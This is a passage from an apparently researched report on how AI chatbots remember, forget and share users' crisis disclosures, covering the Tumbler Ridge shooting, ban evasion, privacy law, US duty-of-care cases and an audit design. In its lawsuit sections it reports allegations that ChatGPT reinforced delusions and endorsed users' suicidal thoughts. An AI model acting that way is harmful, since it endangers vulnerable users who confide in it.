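O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep strengthening its rules for police referrals, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local help, and get better at detecting people who return after a ban, starting with those who pose the highest risk. Some months before the letter, OpenAI had already relaxed its referral rules so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it could refer them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the newer rules. She gave no figures for how many returning users the detection system catches or misses, so outsiders can't check whether it has improved.

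### What has come out since

Reports differ on how many OpenAI employees wanted to call the police. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, reported that about a dozen employees debated it. One family claims in a lawsuit that about a dozen saw an imminent risk and that the company's leaders rejected their suggestion to contact the police, according to Courthouse News. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports the narrower claim that two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

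The families also accuse OpenAI of failing to act when the attacker created the second account, Michigan Public (2026) reported in April. OpenAI says it didn't know about that account until after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If that is true, the dispute is about whether it should have known.

In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn the police. Its lawyers said use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They also said none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

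Those averages can't show whether the June ban changed her behaviour, because the first period includes months before and after it. The figures either combine both accounts or mean that the second account existed before OpenAI closed the first. Sending fewer messages also doesn't mean she was less dangerous, and OpenAI's newer referral rules already allow for the possibility that someone may never tell a chatbot the target.

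On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as guidance on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her view that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she set 8 December for filing the complaints publicly. Her ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

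British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been investigating since June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation focuses on how the chatbot used personal information in its replies, so it may never explain why nobody noticed the second account.

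### A missed referral and a missed link

OpenAI could have referred the attacker to the police in June 2025 with the first account alone. Reviewers had the conversations in front of them, and what she did next on ChatGPT made no difference to that decision. The lawsuit by British Columbia's government concentrates on this point. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province asserts, in a passage quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. (The RCMP is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.)

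Nobody can know whether the call would have been enough. But Castanet reported that police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, so they could have combined OpenAI's warning with information OpenAI didn't have.

If OpenAI had matched her second account to the first but kept its old referral threshold, it would most likely have banned her again, and she might have opened a third account. The link would have been valuable only if reviewers had treated her return to the same subject after a ban as a new reason to worry, and reconsidered calling the police.

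A company that fixes only its referral rules will still lose track of people who return. If it fixes only its detection, it may just ban them faster. Neither change would help Colin much, because his remark breaks no rule and threatens nobody else.

### How providers link accounts, and whom they link by mistake

A provider can use several kinds of information to judge whether two accounts belong to the same person. It has good reason not to publish which kinds it uses or how it weighs them.

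| Kind of information | What it costs in privacy | How it can match the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and payment details | Ties sensitive chats to a name | Relatives share a card or a phone number |
| Device and network information | Records which machines and connections people use | Couples share a tablet, and students share a connection |
| Patterns of use and writing | Requires analysis of what people write and when | People with similar troubles write about similar things |
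| Verified identity | May require a document or a photograph | Errors should be rarer, but people without documents may lose access |

Most of the people who lose privacy have done nothing wrong, because the provider has to examine many new accounts to find the few that belong to banned users.

*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) separates people who return after a ban from people who run several accounts at once. Someone who returns has learned from the first ban and may behave differently as a result. The researchers say a platform could intervene by predicting that someone will return, by detecting the new account soon after it opens, or by matching it to the old one when banning it too. OpenAI matched the accounts in the Tumbler Ridge case later than any of these points.

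Even an accurate system for matching new accounts to banned users produces many false matches. Suppose a provider gains two million new accounts in a month, and 500 of them belong to people it has banned for violent content. A system that finds 80% of the 500 catches 400. If it wrongly matches one in 5,000 of the other accounts, it also flags about 400 innocent people, so about half of its matches are wrong.

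Human reviewers could check 800 accounts in a month, and they should do so before the provider bans anyone. Automatically copying a safety note from one account to another because they appear to match is riskier. If the provider mistook Colin's sister for Colin because they once shared a tablet, the assistant might ask her about a remark he had made in private, which would confuse her and reveal his secret.

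Providers should therefore reserve covert linking for people they have banned over serious threats to others. They could simply ask everyone else at sign-up: "Have you used this service before? You can recover your old account or start afresh." Colin could then get his history back if he had only forgotten his password, or choose a clean start.

### When a ban sends someone to an empty account

A banned user who still wants a chatbot has to open a new account, chat without signing in or switch to a competitor. All three are resets, though the ban itself strictly isn't, because the company imposes it. A distressed person who loses an account over violent messages may therefore start again with an assistant that has no record of the distress or the messages.

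In one suit, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's ban was merely a one-off deactivation that was easy to get around, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). Threat assessment experts told the magazine that attackers often get past companies' restrictions and keep refining their plans.

OpenAI says it has a zero-tolerance policy on using ChatGPT to assist violence. Since at least April 2026, it has said that when it bans a user it may also ban their other accounts, that it tries to detect and stop new ones, and that users can appeal.

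A provider could instead leave the account open with added safeguards. The assistant would refuse to discuss violence in any detail, a safety note would carry over into each new chat, and a trained reviewer would read anything the systems flagged from then on. The person would still have a place to talk, and their chats would stay in a single record where the provider could notice a worsening pattern.

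The drawbacks are serious. The provider would still be serving someone who might be planning an attack, and one mistaken reply could help them. It would also be monitoring that person closely, perhaps for months, because of a flag that might be wrong, and the person could leave anyway.

Suppose ten people flagged for violent conversations would each go on to reveal a serious plan if they kept their accounts, and reviewers would catch six of them. A ban does better only if it stops at least seven of the ten from going further, either because they needed the assistant or because the ban shocked them into stopping. These numbers are guesses, but a company that chooses to ban has to believe that the ban will stop more people than its reviewers would catch.

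Sometimes a ban is clearly right. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked after a woman sued OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. When an identified person may be in danger, it would be very hard to defend leaving the account open for the user's own good. The judge also ordered OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers, so blocking the account did not mean losing the evidence.

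Banning a user makes no sense when the only concern is self-harm. Someone who writes about wanting to die is the person at risk, and a ban could take away the only place where they have said so.

Cases are harder when a user writes both about hating themselves and about hurting classmates. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for contacting the police required a threat to be imminent. A reviewer who isn't sure whether it is would normally want to keep watching the conversation, but a ban makes that impossible. Before banning anyone over violence, reviewers should decide whether to contact the police as though they will never see another message from that person. The ban notice should also list local sources of help that the person can use without an account.

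### Signed-out chats and models on a home computer

A signed-out user has no account for a provider to ban, link or attach a note to, though the provider may still have the messages for a while. Google keeps signed-out Gemini chats for up to 72 hours, according to ConductAtlas' *72-Hour Retention for Signed-Out Users* (2026), an outside record of Google's privacy notice from March. Google keeps temporary chats for the same period, but if Colin had written his day-9 message while signed out, Google wouldn't have stored it under his name.

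OpenAI has agreed to add a notice warning people who use ChatGPT on the web without signing in that it may review their chats and use them for training. The notice would also advise them not to share sensitive information. OpenAI agreed to this after four Canadian privacy regulators found that it had broken privacy laws in developing its early models, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

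That is sensible privacy advice, but for someone who stayed signed out in order to talk about suicide, it is in effect advice to keep quiet. A provider could add a message for every signed-out user: "This chat isn't connected to any earlier one. If you're struggling, you can say so here, and you can open Help and support at any time."

A company could try to recognise signed-out visitors by their devices, but forty people might use the same public library computer in a day, and a warning about one of them would be applied to the rest. Recognising devices would also undermine the choice of people who deliberately avoided an account. The assistant has to treat each signed-out conversation as possibly its only one with that person, so if someone mentions hopelessness, it should ask about it in that conversation.

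Some people run an open model, such as a version of Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, on their own computer. If the whole program runs there, no company receives the conversation, so no one can flag it, review it or write a safety summary. The software may still save a history on the machine, where a spouse or parent could read it. The remaining protection comes from the model's training and whatever the software's developers have built in, perhaps an offline list of helplines or an optional note kept by the user.

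Local models also limit how strict an online provider can usefully be. If all users had to prove their identity before mentioning despair, some would switch to a local model, which nobody monitors.

### What arrives with imported memories

A user who changes provider can sometimes transfer memories. Anthropic's experimental import feature, for example, lets Claude import them from other assistants. Colin's day-9 remark would reach Claude's memory only if ChatGPT had saved it, Colin left it in the text he transferred, and Claude kept it. If each of these had an independent 50% chance of happening, the remark would carry over in one case out of eight.

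The odds may be worse than that, because by default Claude leaves sensitive subjects such as health out of its memory. If the same default applies to imported text, the new assistant would probably receive Colin's job loss and his search for warehouse work, but not his remark about nothing getting better. It would appear to know him quite well while missing a sign that he might be at risk.

A safety summary is even less likely to move with Colin to a new provider. OpenAI describes no way for users to read one, so he can't copy it into another assistant. A flag on his account would also stay with OpenAI. He could request a full export of his data, which OpenAI has promised Canadian regulators it will make easier to understand and use. If the old chat appeared in the export, he would still have to give it to the new assistant, which would have to find the important sentence among months of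 recipes and job applications.

Anyone can test an import with harmless information. The tester who told her assistant about Gerald the tortoise could add that she is allergic to strawberries, import both memories, and ask the new assistant about each. If only the memory of Gerald transfers, the tool may be filtering out health information, and a crisis disclosure might not transfer either. She should repeat the test after any change to the import tool.

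Companies shouldn't transfer crisis disclosures to a new provider automatically. Colin might have switched to leave that night behind, and a two-year-old remark could look recent after the transfer. A better import screen would include one optional question for everyone: "Is there anything you'd like this assistant to keep in mind if you're having a hard time?" The provider could store the answer as safety context, with its date and a record that the user supplied it, and let the user edit or delete it.

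### Whether companies should share warnings

Technology companies already share some warnings about their users. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern, a programme against online child sexual exploitation and abuse. A member that finds an account breaking its rules on child abuse can share a signal, such as an email address, a username or the digital fingerprint of a known image. Other members can check it against their own services and decide for themselves what to do. They are meant to investigate a signal rather than treat it as proof.

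This arrangement is unusually well suited to fighting child abuse. The abuse is a serious crime, software can reliably match known images, and the details companies exchange are mostly about a suspected offender, while sharing them benefits a child.

In self-harm cases, the details shared would belong to the person the companies want to protect. If OpenAI sent ten other companies Colin's email address marked "suicide risk", it would be giving some of his most private information to businesses he may never have dealt with, and perhaps to one where he is applying for a job.

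The warning would also be less reliable. Despair has no digital fingerprint, and nearly half of the flags in the clinicians' check of Ash were wrong. Suppose each company wrongly flags 1% of users who are not at risk, and its errors are independent of the others'. Such a user with accounts at five companies has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, and sharing would pass that mistake to all five. A crisis also passes, but Colin would have to get all five companies to correct or delete their copies of the warning.

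A warning that followed people to every chatbot they tried would also give them more reason to hide suicidal thoughts. Many participants in Knorr and Ammerman's study hid such thoughts from researchers, even though disclosing them might have led only to a phone call.

Threats to other people fall somewhere in between. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence, police had been to her home, and, according to Castanet, she had made a simulation of a shopping-mall massacre on Roblox. A system that linked violent games to violent chats would have picked out a great many teenagers who were never going to hurt anyone, even though the pattern looks obvious in hindsight.

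If a company thinks a threat is credible, telling the police is better than telling a competitor, because the police can check their own records and visit the person's home. If the evidence is too weak for the police, telling a competitor is hard to justify. The case for sharing is strongest for people whom human reviewers have banned for planning violence and who might resume it elsewhere. A programme limited to such people would need an expiry date, an appeal that reached every recipient, and a rule against banning an account on a shared signal alone.

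It is unclear whether companies can legally exchange chats. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI argued that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, barred the release of the logs. Corley ruled that OpenAI had failed to show the law applies to ChatGPT, CityNews reported. The ruling doesn't authorize companies to exchange chats, and privacy laws outside the United States may forbid it.

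For self-harm, only the user should pass a warning from one company's chatbot to another's. Colin could paste two lines of his safety plan into the new assistant, or tell it that he has had a bad month. If he does neither, the assistant has only his question about the car to go on, and the best it can do is answer him well and keep the support button on the screen.

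## Deciding on a request to forget a crisis disclosure

On the morning of day 10, Colin opens a new chat and types "Please forget what I told you last night" instead of looking for a delete button.

The model that receives this message can change saved data only through the tools its software gives it. It can leave the subject alone for the rest of the conversation and, if it has a tool for editing saved memory, remove an entry about his remark. It can't delete last night's chat from his history, erase the company's stored copy or remove a safety summary. Because he has opened a new chat, it may not have access to the remark.

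"Done, I've forgotten it" would therefore be false in most products. Once the software has confirmed that the memory is gone, the chatbot could honestly reply: "I've removed the saved memory, and I won't bring it up unless you do. The chat is still in your history, where you can delete it. The company keeps a copy of deleted chats for up to 30 days and may keep a short safety note, which I can't remove. How are you this morning?"

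The reply doesn't repeat what Colin wrote, in case somebody else is looking at the tablet. Its last question gives him a chance to say more, and if he ignores it, the assistant shouldn't ask again.

The company must decide everything else in advance, including how long the copy lasts, whether a safety note remains after the chat is gone, and who may read either. It must also decide whether a sentence typed to a chatbot counts as a legal request. European law does not require such a request to take a particular form, so ignoring the sentence would be risky. Under California's privacy regulations, a business that receives a deletion request through the wrong channel must either accept it or explain how to submit it properly.

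### What European law lets a company keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The right applies, for example, when a company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, when the person withdraws the consent the company relied on, or when the person objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. A company normally has a month to respond, but can take two more months if the request is complex.

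A company can refuse to delete data it needs to comply with a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. There are also exceptions for free expression, public health, and archives and research, but no exception explicitly mentions a risk of suicide.

The rules are stricter for data about health. Colin's remark might be a borderline case, but a note headed "possible suicide risk" almost certainly counts as health data. The EU's Court of Justice reads the category broadly, and in 2024 it ruled that it includes the details people enter when they order non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy.

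A company needs more than its own legitimate interest to use health data. The obvious legal ground is explicit consent, which Colin can withdraw at any time. Another ground is protecting someone's vital interests, which in practice means saving a life, but for health data it applies only if the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". A hospital can use it for an unconscious patient. Colin is awake and has just written a clear request, so a company that relied on this ground would be treating a low mood as incapacity.

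The ground would fit much better if he had written that he was already hurt and then stopped answering. Even then, it would justify giving an ambulance service his details, but not keeping a note about him for a month.

Trusted Contact is a feature that lets an adult nominate someone for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives the company's legitimate interests as the usual legal basis for processing the nominated person's name and contact details. It gives vital interests as a possible basis in exceptional cases, when someone's life or physical safety is under serious or imminent threat. The passage doesn't give a basis for keeping what the user disclosed.

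National laws can add grounds. The UK, which kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, allows organisations to use health data without consent to safeguard adults at risk. The adult must have care and support needs that leave them unable to protect themselves, and a man who has lost his job and had a bad night doesn't clearly qualify.

If Colin lives in Europe and insists, the company will probably have to erase the note as well as the chat. It could more easily defend taking a few weeks to delete its backups, provided it needs that time and doesn't use them in the meantime.

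### California's deletion right and its two chatbot laws

Californians can ask a business to delete personal information it has collected from them. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend that once by another 45. The exceptions are wider than Europe's. A business may keep information that is reasonably necessary and proportionate for "security and integrity", which the California Consumer Privacy Act defines to include ensuring people's physical safety.

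A provider could argue that a short note about Colin fits that exception. It could also argue that the right doesn't cover the note, because the company wrote it rather than collecting it from him. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and the first would be very hard to apply to a full transcript kept for years.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), companion chatbot operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and operators must publish its details.

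From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they made, without any information that identifies users. A company could therefore count Colin's helpline referral and still delete everything he wrote. SB 243 doesn't require the company to keep or erase his messages.

A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company that complies still has duties under other laws, so it can face a negligence claim. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that it remains uncertain whether this covers general-purpose systems.

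California has gone further for children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, which is named after Adam Raine and had OpenAI's public support, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes a rule that can override a child's request to forget.

The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies once an operator has alerted a parent to a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of their conversations with the chatbot. For at least three years, the operator must then keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and it can't delete the child's account. If OpenAI had alerted Danny's mother about his Sunday message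 under this rule, he could not have had that conversation erased on Monday.

An earlier draft, by contrast, favored deletion. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described a default "ephemeral mode" for children, in which operators would permanently delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent consented to memory. Under that default, Danny's Sunday message would have been deleted by Tuesday night, before he asked for help with his goodbye to the team.

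The final law instead requires operators to turn memory off by default for children, with some leeway for those aged 16 and over. Its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety. California's legislators thus made roughly the same distinction as OpenAI, between remembering a user to personalise replies and remembering a danger.

The record-keeping rule doesn't cover adults or disclosures that nobody noticed. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over failures in a company's crisis protocol, but National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* doesn't list record-keeping among the duties they can sue over.

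### When US law creates a duty to protect someone

A family that sues for negligence has to show that the company owed a duty of care and that its failure to meet that duty caused the harm. The duty is often the hardest part to show. American courts generally don't require people to rescue strangers, even when rescue would be easy. They make exceptions for special relationships in which one side depends on the other for protection, such as those between a jail and its prisoners or a hospital and its patients.

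The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later.

The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that if a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim or calling the police. A later California statute limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

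*Tarasoff* is about violence to other people. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California appeal court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not warned a patient's parents that she might kill herself. A therapist must still treat a suicidal patient with reasonable care, but that duty comes from the therapist-patient relationship, not from *Tarasoff*.

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is closer to Colin's situation. A young man died by suicide after receiving counselling from his church's pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty. One of its concerns was that imposing this duty would discourage people from offering counselling.

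OpenAI could point out that ChatGPT, like the pastors, isn't a licensed therapist, but the comparison is limited because the pastors were individuals offering free counsel and OpenAI sells a product to hundreds of millions of people. A manufacturer can be liable for dangers in its product's design without having any special relationship with the buyer. This helps explain why so many lawsuits against chatbot companies call the chatbot a defective product.

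Cases in which a user threatens someone else are closer to *Tarasoff*. Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* that the woman who sued OpenAI over an alleged stalker claims the company knew he was dangerous. It also reported OpenAI's statement that it suspended his account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn the police.

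### Chatbot makers in court so far

The first important ruling came in the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become dependent on its chatbots. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

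Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. She said only that she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage. In a ruling of this kind, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been negligent.

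Many of the cases against OpenAI have been brought together in San Francisco. Judge Stephen Murphy signed the order in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which include the Raine family's suit, on 3 February 2026. There were then twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

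Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the cases came from several counties and share questions of law and fact. Coordinating them keeps the courts from answering the same questions repeatedly before trial. It doesn't mean that a judge has accepted any of the families' arguments.

Four of the families claim negligence per se, a theory in which breaking a law that protects people can itself establish negligence. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, all four allege that OpenAI violated California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also alleges manslaughter. These claims concern what ChatGPT wrote, so they would be much the same if it had no memory.

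Other claims do depend on what the company had on record. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that at about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). "ChatGPT had twenty-three days to warn a mother," his mother said. The suit was one of three that Tech Justice Law filed in October. The three suits' claims include product liability, negligence and invasion of privacy, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

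A separate federal case over a man who killed his mother and himself is also going ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while the state cases continued, because those cases would not resolve all of its claims. He did not rule on OpenAI's duties.

None of these rulings settles whether a company must act on something a user disclosed in an earlier chat, let alone whether it must keep the disclosure after the user asks it to forget. For now, the uncertainty gives companies mixed incentives. If a company stores a warning and does nothing, the record is evidence that it knew, so its lawyers might prefer to keep less while its clinical advisers want to keep more. But a family could argue that a chatbot designed to forget a suicidal user is a defective product.

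### Whether a chatbot is more like a clinician or a helpline

If Colin had told a psychologist that he couldn't see anything getting better, he could not have had the note erased the next day. In California, psychologists must keep patients' records for at least seven years after treatment ends. US health privacy law lets patients ask for a correction and, if the clinician refuses, add a statement of disagreement, but the original entry stays.

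Clinicians keep records because someone will use them. The psychologist reads the note before Colin's next appointment and can phone him if he misses it. The profession that requires the note also trains the person who writes it and punishes anyone who gossips about it. Colin would also know from the start that he was a patient.

None of that is true of Colin's late-night chat. He began by asking about sleep, and nobody will phone if he doesn't come back. A company that keeps a record for the same reason as a clinician, but doesn't do the clinician's work, intrudes on Colin while giving him very little of the care.

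An anonymous helpline seems closer to what he expected. Samaritans keeps little information about its callers, and accepts that it will sometimes miss a warning sign as a result, so that people will be willing to call.

But Colin's provider also helps with his job hunt, which Samaritans wouldn't do. It has his account, a memory of that job hunt and perhaps his payment details. If it erased only the crisis, it would keep the information that is useful to it and drop the one part that might require some effort. A helpline also gives each caller a trained volunteer's full attention, so less depends on what the previous volunteer heard.

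California's legislators have not fully decided whether companion chatbots should act like clinicians either. Adam's Law restricts the chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children's mental health unless they are regulated medical devices, which suggests that lawmakers don't want them in that role. Yet in the most serious cases it requires the operator to keep records for years, as a clinician would.

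For an adult using a general-purpose chatbot, the helpline is the better model. It matches what he is likely to expect, and there is no clinician to read the record. The case for it is weaker if a company sells its chatbot as mental health support or encourages users to rely on it as a companion that remembers them. That company has invited users to depend on it, which makes a duty of care more plausible.

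### Arguments for honouring the request, and for limiting it

Colin is an adult, the remark is his, and he has clearly chosen to have it forgotten. People in a crisis sometimes ask to be forgotten so that nobody will interfere, but people also ask because they are embarrassed after a bad night. The request looks the same in both cases, so a company that assumed the worst would overrule many people who are able to decide for themselves.

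The company also has reason to agree to his request because keeping a note could damage his trust. If the assistant accepts the request on day 10 and a note then changes its reply on day 20, he may conclude that it lied to him. He might then hide suicidal thoughts, like the adults who did so to avoid a researcher's phone call. Telling him about the note at once would keep him from feeling deceived, but some people will say less if they know about it.

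The argument for limiting the request is that the danger can last longer than the wish to forget. On day 10, Colin may simply feel better. Ten days later, the car paperwork is worrying because of his remark, and by then nobody can ask him to reconsider the deletion. The argument is weak, though, if the company would not use the remark.

Threats to other people are different. If he had written that he was going to hurt his former manager, he couldn't waive the manager's safety by asking the chatbot to forget. The counterargument is that a vague outburst isn't a threat, and that a company that receives a credible threat should contact the police rather than rely on a note that makes its chatbot more careful.

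Deletion can also destroy evidence that a family later needs. The Raine and Carrier families built their cases on surviving chats. Mathias Habib's parents can cite the hour when he allegedly asked about ending his life. If he had deleted that chat immediately, the copy that OpenAI ordinarily keeps for 30 days would have lasted until about 29 April, a week after his death, which is less time than most grieving parents would need to find a lawyer.

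OpenAI could need the same evidence, since its defence against the Raine family relies on a full reading of the chats. The woman's lawyers could get the alleged stalker's logs only because OpenAI still had them.

Colin may not want his sister to read what he wrote, even after his death. Keeping every deleted disclosure for years would also put everyone's privacy at risk for the sake of the few people who become the subject of a lawsuit. A company could instead stop scheduled deletions for an account as soon as a family reports a death, and keep the text sealed until a court decides who may see it.

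European law gives living people a similar option. If Colin needed the chat for a legal claim of his own, he could ask the company to store it but not use it.

### Trusted Contact as consent given in advance

A company has less need to overrule Colin in a crisis if it has asked him beforehand what he would want. OpenAI began offering a way to do this on 7 May 2026, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult with a personal account can nominate one other adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept.

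If OpenAI's automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to the contact first. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, as they do for parental alerts. If they are concerned, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but none of the chat.

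Colin's day-9 remark would probably not have triggered an alert, since he never mentioned suicide. If he had written something explicit, and had nominated his sister when he was well, she might have phoned him that night. Asking the assistant on day 10 to forget the conversation would not undo her call. Such a call could do more than any note for someone who wants help but finds it hard to ask.

Trusted Contact is much looser than what philosophers call a Ulysses contract, a promise that binds one's later self. Colin can remove his sister at any time, even during a crisis, although she will receive a brief message telling her so, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. That message might prompt her to call him, but it could also cause trouble for someone trying to remove a controlling partner.

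OpenAI doesn't say whether Trusted Contact works in temporary chats, either in its instructions for the feature or in its description of temporary chats. It might work, because OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat that reviewers could read. But they may not read it, so a person using a temporary chat can't count on their contact being notified.

OpenAI says that it won't send a conversation to reviewers or alert the contact unless ChatGPT has first told the user that it might. Anyone who sees that notice in a temporary chat will know that the feature covers temporary chats. The lack of a notice doesn't show that they're excluded, because the system may have found no cause for concern. As with parental alerts, OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the user deletes the chat during a review.

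When a user first turns on memory, a provider could ask for the same kind of advance consent with a question such as "If you ever tell us you may hurt yourself and later delete the chat, may we keep a short safety note for 30 days?" People who agree would be protected by their own earlier decision rather than the company's. In Europe they could still change their minds, because consent there must be as easy to withdraw as to give. Colin's message on day 10 might well count as withdrawing it.

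### Four ways to answer Colin

The table assumes that Colin makes his request on day 10 and that the note and the stored copy follow the 30-day limits used earlier.

| Answer | What remains on day 20 | What a court could still obtain then | Facts that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deletion | Nothing | Nothing | A vague remark, an adult able to decide, or a provider that would make no use of a note |
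| Deletion of content, with a short-lived flag | A dated note, until day 39 | The note | A recent, explicit statement about himself, and a provider that told users about its notes in advance |
| Delayed deletion | The full text, hidden from him, until day 40 | The full text | A possible mistake, or a review that has not finished |
| Open refusal | The full text, in view or in a sealed store | The full text | A legal duty to keep it, or a credible threat to someone else |

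Full deletion is the easiest answer to explain but the hardest to carry out, because the company has to find the memory, the chat, any files and the note, and then clear its back-ups. It suits a user who has recovered or whose record is wrong. It disadvantages the few people whose later messages would have been interpreted differently alongside the disclosure they deleted.

Deleting the content but keeping a flag preserves most of the warning with the least text. The flag should be a short note like the one described earlier. This option is also the most likely to feel like a trick to the user, so a company that has never told users that it keeps notes shouldn't choose it.

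Delayed deletion is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already do with their stored copies. It preserves the evidence for a while, but it keeps the whole conversation, including the embarrassing parts, to save the small part that is useful. If the company's safety systems can't use the copy, it won't protect Colin on day 20. If they can, the company should tell him that his words are still in use, and it has little reason to keep the full copy instead of writing a note and deleting the rest. A delay is easiest to justify for a few hours or days, while a reviewer decides whether someone is in danger.

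An open refusal would not mislead Colin, though it sounds the harshest of the options. A company has to refuse when a court order or a law such as Adam's Law requires it to keep the conversation. Where the law allows, it may also refuse when a user has made a credible threat against another person and then asks it to delete the evidence. It should explain the reason and give the date when the duty ends or the company will review it. It should also keep the text out of ordinary memory, so that the chatbot doesn't use a teenager's crisis disclosure for personalisation just because the law requires the company to store it.

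When Colin asks, the company should delete the chat and the memory. If its safety systems have written a note, the company should tell him that the note exists, what it is for and when it expires, and let him ask for it to be deleted too. If he asks, the company should agree, because his remark was vague and he is an adult. The assistant would then have only the question about the car on day 20. This is a real loss, but the company should accept it.

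If he had written that he intended to kill himself, the company would have a stronger reason to keep the note until it expired, even if he objected. California law may permit this. European law probably doesn't unless a national safeguarding rule applies, so the company would have to erase the note there and rely on what the assistant does while he is still talking to it.

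## Testing whether safety and privacy both survive a reset

An outside auditor can test a provider's privacy and safety promises together by giving invented users a history, resetting it in several ways and comparing what the assistant writes next. The comparison can show whether the assistant can still reach a copy of a disclosure like Colin's after the provider agreed to delete it, and whether a safety note the provider promised to keep makes any difference to the reply.

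The auditor should use only simulated users, because it would be unethical to delete the histories of real people at risk to see whether they come to harm.

### One history, six endings

The auditor writes a script of four conversations like Colin's and types the user's side into a new account over 20 real days, so that notes and stored copies age as they would for a customer. The user's messages stay the same whatever the assistant replies. On day 20 the auditor asks about the car under one of six conditions. The table uses ChatGPT because it has both kinds of temporary chat.

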